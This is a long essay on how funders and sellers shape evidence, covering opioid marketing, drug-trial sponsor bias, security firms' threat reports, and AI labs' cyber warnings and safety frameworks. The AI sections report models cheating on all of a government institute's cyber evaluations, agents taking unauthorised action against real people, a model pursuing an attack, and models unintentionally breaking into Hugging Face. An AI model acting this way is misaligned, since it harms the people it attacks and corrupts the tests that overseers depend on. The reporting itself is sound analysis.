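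The headline's word "kickbacks" is too strong for most of what McCaskill's staff found. They showed that the groups took the money and that many of them repeated messages that suited the donors, such as opposition to federal advice to prescribe fewer opioids, but not that a donor had dictated what any group said. People in severe pain had their own reasons to resist limits on the drugs they relied on, and a group whose views already suited the donors would have attracted donations without changing them.

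The Senate's figures also start in 2012, when opioid prescribing in the United States was at its peak, so they leave out the years when the message spread. The funding of the American Pain Foundation, which presented itself as the voice of patients, is better evidence for that period. In 2010, about 90% of its roughly $5 million in income came from drug and device companies, according to the news organisation ProPublica. The foundation closed in 2012, just as another Senate committee began to ask about its funding.

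### What the courts established

The clearest evidence against Purdue is its own admissions. In 2007 an affiliate, the Purdue Frederick Company, pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin with intent to defraud or mislead. It admitted that some employees had told doctors the drug was less addictive and less likely to be abused than other opioids. The company and three executives paid $634.5 million. In 2020 Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty to three more felonies. Two were conspiracies to pay kickbacks, one to doctors who gave talks for the company and the other to a health records firm whose software prompted doctors to treat pain. In November 2025 a bankruptcy judge approved a settlement worth about $7.4 billion from Purdue and the Sackler family, which owned it.

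Other companies' cases ended less clearly. In 2019, an Oklahoma judge found that Johnson & Johnson had marketed opioids misleadingly and ordered it to pay $465 million. The state's supreme court threw out the judgment two years later, ruling that public nuisance law did not cover the sale of a legal product. In 2021, a California judge ruled for Johnson & Johnson and three other manufacturers because the plaintiffs had not shown that misleading marketing led to medically inappropriate prescriptions. A few months before that ruling, Johnson & Johnson had agreed to pay up to $5 billion in a national settlement without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement is much weaker evidence of wrongdoing than a guilty plea, since a company may settle because it is guilty or because trials are expensive and unpredictable.

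Economists have found evidence linking OxyContin's marketing to overdose deaths. When the drug came out in 1996, five states required doctors to write opioid prescriptions on special forms in triplicate. Purdue expected poor sales there and marketed the drug less. Abby Alpert and colleagues found in 2022 that the other states received more than twice as much OxyContin per person in the years after the launch. They also found that overdose deaths, which had followed similar trends in both groups of states before the launch, then rose much faster in the states without the requirement.

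Purdue's argument was persuasive partly because its first step was true. Doctors did undertreat pain, and opioids do relieve it, at least for a time. It did not follow that opioids were the best way to treat a bad back over several years, or that few patients would become addicted. Those claims needed separate evidence, and there were hardly any long trials of opioids for chronic pain. Yet a doctor who doubted the safety claim in 1998 could seem not to care about pain. When Erin Krebs and colleagues ran a year-long trial with 240 patients, published in 2018, opioids did no better than other painkillers for chronic back pain or arthritis of the hip and knee.

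Patients still had pain that needed treatment after the claim that opioids were safe was discredited. When official advice turned against opioids in 2016, some doctors abruptly cut off long-term patients, a number of whom suffered withdrawal, uncontrolled pain or worse. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention rewrote its guideline in 2022, partly to discourage this.

### Who decides where a disease begins

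Opioid makers enlarged their market by persuading doctors to treat more of the people already in pain. A drug's market also grows when the definition of a disease broadens. Panels of medical specialists set these definitions, and a slight change in a diagnostic threshold can make millions more people count as ill.

Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues (2013), in *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry*, examined 16 publications containing US panels' latest decisions about 14 common conditions. Ten publications widened the definition of a disease, one narrowed it, and the effect of the other five was unclear. None of the publications rigorously assessed how the change might harm people who became patients because of it. In the 14 panels that published disclosures, an average of 75% of members had financial ties to drug or device companies, and those with ties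 typically had them with seven companies.

A 2003 panel on high blood pressure created a category, "pre-hypertension", for people whose readings had previously counted as normal. Nine of its 11 members had industry ties. Bristol-Myers Squibb, Merck and Novartis, which all sold drugs for high blood pressure, each had ties to eight members.

Moynihan and colleagues say that their data cannot show whether industry money widened the definitions, because nearly every panel had many members with ties, leaving no comparison group. Even the panel that narrowed a definition, for anaemia in kidney disease, had 15 members with ties out of 17. In 2017 a new panel whose members reported no relevant industry ties also widened a definition. It lowered the threshold for high blood pressure again, which raised the share of American adults with the condition from about 32% to 46%. Specialists may favour early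 diagnosis even without payment, because they spend their careers treating people who came to them too late.

Wider definitions can also help patients. *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment* gives the example of high blood pressure, where an early diagnosis can lead people to change how they live or start useful medication. Its more doubtful example is restless legs syndrome, which campaigns have promoted as widespread and severe, and for which treating mild cases may do more harm than good. Telling such cases apart requires weighing the benefit to the new patients against the harm, which the panels did not do.

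The Institute of Medicine recommended in 2009 that such panels should generally exclude people with conflicts of interest, and repeated much of this advice in 2011. The share of panel members with ties did not fall at first. It was 76% on the panels that published in 2012, compared with 74% before.

### Trials paid for by the manufacturer

Sponsor bias is easier to study in drug trials because there are thousands of them and most name their funders. The standard summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. The review combined 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

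Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The reviewers rated the evidence for the first result as moderate quality and for the second as low quality. They had only four papers on side effects, and the resulting estimate was too uncertain to be useful.

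Recent trials look similar. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined the 600 most cited trials. Companies helped to fund 409 of them, and 364 of those (89%) favoured the sponsor's treatment. The figure was 92% where industry was the only funder and 80% where it shared the cost. These percentages probably overstate the pattern in medicine as a whole, because researchers cite a successful trial of a new cancer drug far more often than a failed one.

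### How a sponsor can tilt a result without falsifying data

A company that pays for a trial makes or influences a long series of choices. Many of them are defensible individually, and none requires fabricating data.

The conflict of interest begins when a company chooses which question to study. Merck ran a trial to show that its painkiller Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems than naproxen, an older drug. This was worth knowing, because stomach bleeding is a serious side effect of such painkillers. But the stomach results did not show how the drug affected the heart, and in 2004 Merck withdrew Vioxx because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

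A trial's result also depends on which patients it enrolls. An independent review in 1996 found that St John's wort, a herbal remedy, worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer then backed a trial of the herb in people with major depression and reported that it did not work. Both findings may be correct, but the second was more useful to Pfizer, which sold the rival antidepressant Zoloft.

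The choice of comparator, the treatment that the new drug has to beat, also affects a trial's result. A placebo or an obsolete drug is easier to beat than the best existing drug. The comparator's dose can matter as much as the choice of drug. Too low a dose makes the comparator look ineffective, and too high a dose causes more side effects. Several trials of newer antipsychotic drugs compared them with large doses of haloperidol, an old one. John Geddes and colleagues found in 2000 that when trials used moderate doses instead, the newer drugs were no more effective and no better tolerated overall, although they still caused fewer movement problems.

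Then the company decides what to measure and when. Of 192 trials that compared statins, which lower cholesterol, with each other or with other drugs, 189 reported only indirect measures such as cholesterol levels, according to *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*. Patients care more about whether they have a heart attack, but a trial that counts heart attacks takes years and thousands of people. The timing can also favor the drug. The main published report on the arthritis drug Celebrex in 2000 covered the first six months of treatment, when the drug seemed to cause fewer serious ulcers than older drugs. The researchers had followed many patients for longer, and over the full period the advantage largely disappeared.

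Analysts can also reach a different answer from the same data. In the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), David Michaels of George Washington University described how consultants for diesel engine makers reanalysed a government study that had linked exhaust to lung cancer in miners. The link disappeared when they changed the parameters.

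The last choice is whether to publish. Suppose two drugs are equally good and ten trials compare them. By chance, each drug comes out ahead in five. If the maker of one drug publishes its five wins and only one of its losses, a doctor who reads every published trial will see that drug win five times out of six, even if every one of those trials was flawless.

Erick Turner and colleagues compared the antidepressant trials that companies had submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with those published in medical journals. The FDA considered 38 of 74 trials positive, and the companies published all but one of them. Of the other 36, they published three as negative and 11 in a way that made them look positive, and left 22 unpublished. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA considered only 51% of all the trials positive. Turner's group later found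 that selective reporting inflated the apparent benefit of newer antidepressants about half as much as it had for the older ones.

Even when results are published, researchers have some freedom in how they word their conclusions. Lundh and colleagues found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies.

### The companies' reply

Drug companies can answer much of this criticism. A late-stage trial costs $35 million on average, so no sensible company runs one on a drug it expects to fail. The Institute of Medicine committee listed this first among possible explanations for the link between funding and results. If companies test only their most promising compounds, and universities also test doubtful ones, company trials will succeed more often even without bias.

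Company trials are not sloppy. Cochrane's reviewers found that sponsored studies were better than others at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment, and no worse at assigning patients at random. Siena and colleagues found that 92% of trials funded only by industry made their full protocol available, compared with 72% of other trials. But only one of these 303 industry-funded trials had made its data available to other researchers, compared with 15 of the other 297.

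A trial can favour its sponsor's drug even when its measurements are sound, as happened with statins. A 2007 analysis found that statin trials strongly tended to favour the sponsor's drug. In 2014, Huseyin Naci and colleagues examined how far each statin lowered cholesterol at each dose. Once they accounted for drug and dose, company trials and independent trials gave similar results. The sponsor's drug had often done better because the trial compared it with a weaker drug or dose. Such comparisons could still mislead a doctor.

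Careful choice of drugs cannot fully explain why company-funded trials favour the sponsor's product, though. In 2006, Stephan Heres and colleagues reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotics directly with each other and found that 90% of the company-funded ones favoured the sponsor's drug. Trials comparing olanzapine with risperidone favoured whichever drug the sponsor made, but the two drugs cannot each be better than the other for the same patients.

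In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024), the economist Tamar Oostrom compared trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics in which different funders had tested exactly the same pair of drugs. Because the drugs are the same, differences in the results can't be explained by companies choosing to fund more promising drugs. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor came out ahead of Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials Wyeth paid for, and in one of the three trials with other funding.

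Her comparison for paroxetine, another antidepressant, shows how the calculation works. When its maker was involved, 47% of patients on paroxetine improved, as did 31% of those on a placebo. Without the maker, the figures were 25% and 23%. The effect of sponsorship is the difference between the two gaps:

(47 − 31) − (25 − 23) = 16 − 2 = 14 percentage points

Oostrom found that across 509 published trials, a drug's advantage over its comparators was 49% larger when its manufacturer was involved. Companies did tend to test more effective drugs, as they had argued, but they also chose weaker competitors. The 49% estimate excludes both effects.

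Oostrom found that differences in dose, trial length and patients' age, sex and severity of illness explained almost none of the gap, though her estimate was imprecise and she could not observe everything about how the trials ran. Publication explained much more, because companies were far more likely to publish a trial if their drug had done well in it, while the result made little difference for other funders. She estimates that unpublished trials could account for between half and nine tenths of the gap, if the trials nobody has seen resemble the unpublished ones she found. The gap also shrank after 2005, when leading journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance.

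The best evidence that sponsorship itself changes what doctors read comes mainly from antidepressant trials. Doctors measure depression by scoring a patient's behaviour on a scale, and patients on placebo often improve a lot, so results can shift more easily than when the outcome is death. The antipsychotic trials were too few to show a clear effect on their own. In heart medicine, *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* reports no link between industry funding and the size of a treatment's effect. But only 12% of the trials in that analysis had no industry funding, so it could easily have missed a link.

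A drug company's control over trial results may matter more than its funding. *Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry* covers 82 company-funded trials of antibody drugs. Where the company owned the data and the right to publish, 81% of trials favoured the drug, compared with 63% where it did not. This evidence is only suggestive, because the sample is small and companies may keep tighter control of the drugs they find most promising.

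Comparisons of this kind are getting harder to make because independent trials are becoming scarcer. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* examined who had sponsored the registered studies of newly approved US drugs. Industry's share rose unevenly from 45% for drugs approved in 2016 to 80% for those approved in 2024. Many new drugs may soon have no independent trial to compare with the manufacturer's.

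## Security companies and AI labs that warn of cyberattacks and sell defences

Hacking is harder to measure independently than the effects of drugs. Independent drug trials are getting scarcer, but a university with enough money and patients can still run one. Victims of hacking often keep attacks quiet, and the companies that investigate these attacks also sell protection. Their free reports are therefore a main public source on hacking by governments and organised groups.

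### Which attacks reach the public

A typical threat-intelligence company tracks hackers, gives away some findings, sells fuller reports to subscribers and charges extra to protect a customer's network. The free reports advertise the paid services, since a company that can analyse a sophisticated attack on a foreign ministry looks able to protect a bank. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, then a researcher at the security company Kaspersky, wrote that such a report was meant to be "a PR-coup" that would attract customers and the industry's respect.

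*A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2021) examined how the business of selling defences affects what the public learns about cyberattacks. It analysed 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 by security companies and 71 by independent research centres. Only 82 of the company reports (13%) discussed attacks on civil society, such as campaign groups, activists and journalists, and 22 (4%) made them the main subject. Eight tracked the use of commercial spyware, although by 2018 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had found signs of it in 51 countries.

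These percentages alone do not prove neglect, because nobody knows what share of all attacks hits civil society. The reports on APT28, a hacking group that US prosecutors have tied to Russian military intelligence, are better evidence. In one APT28 campaign investigated by the Citizen Lab, 21% of the targets belonged to civil society and 24% worked in government. SecureWorks, a security company, put civil society's share at 36% in another campaign. Yet only 15 of the 57 company reports on APT28 mentioned civil society, and two made it a priority.

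Companies also tended to name the governments that their mostly Western customers already feared. In 35 of the 40 cases where they attributed an attack on civil society to a state, they named China, Russia or Iran. Independent researchers more often named other governments, including those of Ethiopia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia.

Even if every one of these company reports is accurate, someone who read them all would conclude that hackers mainly threaten large organisations, the ones that can afford protection. The companies may well inflate threats to their customers, as other researchers have argued, but they also understate the danger to people who will never buy from them.

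Ronald Deibert founded the Citizen Lab, which looks for attacks on civil society, so his comparison group has its own bias. Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge this and say their counts cannot prove that the profit motive caused the gap. Attacks on activists are often technically simple, and engineers may find them less interesting to write about.

### How one answer becomes $10 billion

Estimates of what cybercrime costs have a different weakness, which would exist even if nobody had anything to sell. Florêncio and Herley, in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, explain it with some simple arithmetic. Suppose 1,000 people answer a survey about identity theft, and researchers scale up the answers to a population of 200 million. Each respondent then stands for 200,000 people. If one of them claims to have lost $50,000 and the other 999 report no loss, the national estimate is:

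$50,000 × (200,000,000 / 1,000) = $10 billion

Nobody checks whether survey respondents lost the money they report losing. Errors in their reports do not cancel out, because a respondent can overstate a loss by any amount but cannot report a loss below zero. The problem is worse for rare crimes. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% habitually make things up, half of the reported losses could be invented.

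In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission surveyed about 4,900 people on identity theft and threw out two answers that looked wrong. Including them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimated losses, roughly tripling the total. A security company has less reason than the commission, which had no product to sell, to look for such errors, because they make its market look larger.

Florêncio and Herley found public estimates of the cost of cybercrime, made within about two years of each other, that ranged from $560 million, from a Cisco researcher, to about $1 trillion, which AT&T's security chief gave in written testimony to a US Senate committee. The estimates differ partly because the people who gave them did not define what they were counting. Florêncio and Herley both worked for Microsoft, which could gain from either a high or a low estimate because it sells security products and also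 makes much of the software that criminals attack, but anyone can redo their arithmetic.

Companies still cite such figures when they launch products. In April 2026, when the AI lab Anthropic announced a model for finding security flaws, it wrote that cybercrime might cost about $500 billion a year, but acknowledged that the cost was hard to estimate.

### Mythos, Glasswing and Astra

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model Claude Mythos Preview could outdo "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

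Anthropic gave defenders access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of putting the model on general sale. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It argued that less careful developers would soon have similar models, so defenders should use the head start to find and fix flaws.

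OpenAI issued a similar warning four months later about its model Astra. OpenAI's own safety framework, which sets out the dangers the company tests for and how it will respond, has a top cybersecurity rating called "Critical". A model earns the rating if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

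OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, it said Astra had reached the level and that the company would release the model broadly but limit the strongest cyber functions to trusted testers. SecurityWeek reported that in OpenAI's own tests Astra had found two previously unknown flaws by itself and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

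### What the labs earn from restricted access

Once the free credits run out, Glasswing participants pay Anthropic $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they send to Mythos Preview and $125 for every million it produces. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than $100 million, since it values them at its own prices. In October Anthropic opened a wider programme that also covers newer models and has three levels of access for security professionals who qualify. OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, to the public with restrictions. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported that customers who want wider access must pass an extra security review.

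OpenAI and Anthropic also want to sell shares. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described them as trying to convince investors that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks.

The labs' products also contribute to the threat. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though OpenAI had not intended this. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI admitted on 26 August that it could have reacted sooner. A day later, it joined Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies in an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Many of the signatories could sell those organisations products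 or services to help them prepare.

Restricting a model costs a lab money too. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview, and OpenAI delayed some of its own work. These costs make the labs' warnings easier to believe, but they are hard to estimate because limited access can also bring good publicity, and the labs later widened access.

### The charge that the warnings are marketing

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who used to run AI research at Meta, dismissed the Mythos announcement as nonsense and self-delusion. Public Policy's *I dubbi del settore sulle reali capacità del nuovo modello di Anthropic* also quoted Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, who called the model overrated. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the world had to take the cyber threat from Mythos seriously, but that Anthropic was known for using fear as a strategy.

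If the labs were exaggerating, whether for marketing or because they had deluded themselves, outside testers should have found the models much weaker than the labs said.

LeCun also accused Anthropic of wanting favourable rules. In Xataka's *Yann LeCun, padrino de la IA*, he called Anthropic and a few others a lobby against open AI, which they consider inherently dangerous. Limits on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, would remove some of the labs' cheapest competitors. LeCun has a stake in this argument too, because he now runs his own AI company, AMI Labs.

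The Glasswing announcement is weak evidence for this charge. It asked governments to help assess and reduce security risks from AI and to help the United States and its allies keep their lead, but it did not ask for limits on open-weight models. A reputation for danger can also hurt a lab. In June the US government barred non-citizens, including some Anthropic staff, from using the company's Fable 5.

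### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has run the most useful outside tests. It sells no defences, though it depends on the labs for early access to their models. Its testers build simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and measure how far a model can get into them without human help.

In April 2026 AISI tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos improved substantially on its predecessor but, judging by these averages, by less than the announcement suggested.

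OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Claude Mythos. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* noted that the simulated network had no active defences, and that AISI considered such abilities partly a by-product of models getting better at programming and acting autonomously. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that a newer version of Mythos then completed the attack on this network in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

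AISI also estimates how quickly models are improving. It measures the longest cybersecurity task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that newer models had again outpaced projections.

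AISI's harder range, Zero Energy, took five months to build with help from the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The testers gave this network stronger protections and did not deliberately build in a way to break through it. They told the models what to obtain but gave no hints. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

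Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, not counting one run that an unrelated fault cut short. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

The test had serious limits, most of which Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists:

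- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
- The network had automated protection, but no security staff watched it or responded to the attack.
- AISI had turned off one standard Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The network was small, had no real users and did not rely on cloud services, as most organisations now do.
- A setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they still had no passwords.

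Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it can evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. AISI said that better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

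Despite these limits, the tests are strong evidence against the claim that the labs invented the danger. AISI, which has nothing to sell, had underestimated the models. It had expected that none released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

During a routine test in 2026, AISI also saw AI agents take sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack. In July, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, which is a reason to be careful with exact scores.

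### Which claims held up

The evidence for OpenAI's "Critical" rating is good but incomplete. The Zero Energy compromise resembles the part of the definition about attacking a hardened target when given a general goal. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reported that AISI thought its findings supported the rating. Because of the setup error, nobody yet knows how the models would perform if they started outside the network.

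Evidence about real systems is more mixed. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the commercial testing company Irregular set the model challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any at the highest difficulty level.

The thousands of flaws that Mythos reportedly found are harder to check. Anthropic described three cases in some detail: a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, and a combination of flaws in Linux. It says the maintainers have fixed all of these. The projects develop their code in public, so programmers can inspect the repairs. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also tested the model, and Xataka called the results of such tests impressive but not revolutionary.

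For many of the other flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a document but does not reveal its contents. When Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic had written the document by April. This is a sensible way to keep a flaw secret until someone fixes it. But outsiders cannot tell from a hash whether the flaw is serious, or even real, so they cannot verify the total until they see the details.

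| Claim | Outside evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos can carry out long attacks by itself | AISI confirmed this on weakly defended simulated networks |
| Astra can attack hardened networks by itself | AISI confirmed this in one simulation, with the models starting partly inside |
| Mythos found thousands of serious flaws | Outsiders can inspect the published fixes, but cannot yet verify the total |
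| Similar abilities will spread quickly | GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos in AISI's tests, and the gap to open-weight models had narrowed |
| Astra refuses 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with attacks | This is OpenAI's figure from its own set of tests |
| Organisations have only months to prepare | This is a forecast, which no test of a model can confirm |

In mid-2026, AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. But AISI warned that these results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the more recent jumps by Mythos and GPT-5.5.

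Official warnings add less support for the "months" forecast than they might seem to. In June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said of the threat, "The timeline is not years, it is months." CyberScoop noted that the statement cited no specific secret evidence. The agencies may have had some, or they may have relied largely on the same models and company results as everyone else.

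Critics of the labs can exaggerate too. Marcus, who had called Mythos overrated in April, published a post in October titled "Breaking news: U.S. banks are taking hits from AI agents". *The Rhetoric of AI Panic* (Lawson, 2026) uses the post as a case study in how writers blur fact and speculation about cyberattacks to advance the story they prefer about AI.

### The cryptography findings

AI models have also found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two such findings. Anthropic researchers used Mythos Preview to seriously weaken HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers, and to improve attacks on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.

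Other cryptographers can examine these claims. A complete attack is fairly easy to test because anyone with the code can see whether it works. Specialists need longer to confirm a modest improvement on an existing attack. The HAWK result contradicts LeCun's remark, reported by Xataka, that AI does not yet generate new knowledge.

The labs have not published the details of a more sensitive discovery that became known in December. The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, under which only small, defined teams working closely with the agency would continue the research.

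Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) covered a joint statement that the two companies issued on 5 December. They said they had independently found weaknesses in cryptography, had promptly told the US government, and saw no "immediate threat" to the public. They appeared to be continuing their research, and argued that slowing it "will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries".

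The companies have a good case for secrecy. Replacing a widely used system could take years, and publishing a weakness in it before then would help attackers more than defenders. But without the details, independent cryptographers cannot tell which systems are at risk, whether the companies are right that the danger is not immediate, or how much of the work the AI did.

Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's technical director, has confirmed part of the story, saying that there was a discovery and that it was new and "valid". His word is stronger evidence than the labs' because his agency does not sell AI. But the NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which, like the NSA, breaks foreign codes as well as protecting its own country's. Both agencies could have reasons other than protecting the public to keep a weakness secret.

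The AI labs' argument against slowing down also serves their own interests, and outsiders cannot judge it without knowing how difficult a given software weakness was to find. A pause would achieve little if a foreign government could find the same weakness with a model that anyone can download, but it might keep others from finding it for some time if the discovery took an unreleased model and a great deal of computing power.

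The labs could partly remedy this by publishing a hash for each secret finding, like Anthropic's from April, to show later what they knew and when. They could also let a few independent cryptographers check the work in confidence. For now, the labs are consulting the US government on what to disclose and when, so the government that reportedly asked for the pause also influences when outsiders can check the claim.

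## AI labs that define and measure catastrophic risk

Outside testers can check whether a model breaks into a simulated network, but the labs' larger warnings are about events that have never happened, such as someone starting a pandemic with a model's help or an AI system escaping human control. The labs wrote the working definitions of these dangers and run most of the tests for them. A lab can also rewrite its own rules as its models get close to the limits they set.

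### One safety framework, step by step

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted broadly similar ones. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced most of the earlier text.

The company starts by choosing which dangers to cover. Version 3.0 sets capability thresholds for four kinds of AI system:

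- Systems that significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons.
- Systems that help expert teams to make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19.
- Systems with enough access and independence inside an important organisation, such as an AI company, that they could sabotage it and make a later catastrophe more likely.
- Systems that automate or dramatically speed up research, above all research on AI itself.

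The list has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic still kept Mythos Preview off general sale in April because of its hacking ability, so the company acts on dangers outside the list, but at its own discretion.

Anthropic also decides where each threshold lies. It would consider the research threshold met once AI could produce as much progress in one year as the field made in two years between 2018 and 2024. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic said it meant the pace of progress, which is harder to double because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

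Anthropic's specialists assess the risk and draft a Risk Report, which other employees review. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined the part of the February report on automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It concluded that the evidence did not establish that the risk was very low, although other evidence persuaded METR that it was.

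The chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that can appoint four of the seven directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, chief executive Dario Amodei and the six other co-founders each hold a stake worth more than $20 billion. The founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve the trust.

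Judgements about whether a model has crossed a risk threshold can be very close. In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration of its AI progress at "less than a factor of 2", where 2 is the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR as well as Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

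Anthropic publishes the reports with redactions. Version 3.0 required an outside review only if a report covered a model above the research threshold and left out information that outsiders would need. Anthropic decided whether each condition was met. A later amendment let the trust request reviews and approve the reviewers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative.

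Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redaction made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could also show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but readers cannot tell how much of the redaction each accounts for.

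The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. There had been eight versions by the end of May 2026, and Anthropic keeps the old ones online with a log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, the company made what it called a minor revision, changing a footnote so that the security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders.

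### How the other labs' frameworks differ

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk in April 2025, but five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Both companies were looking at the same technology, so the science did not determine which dangers they included.

| | Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
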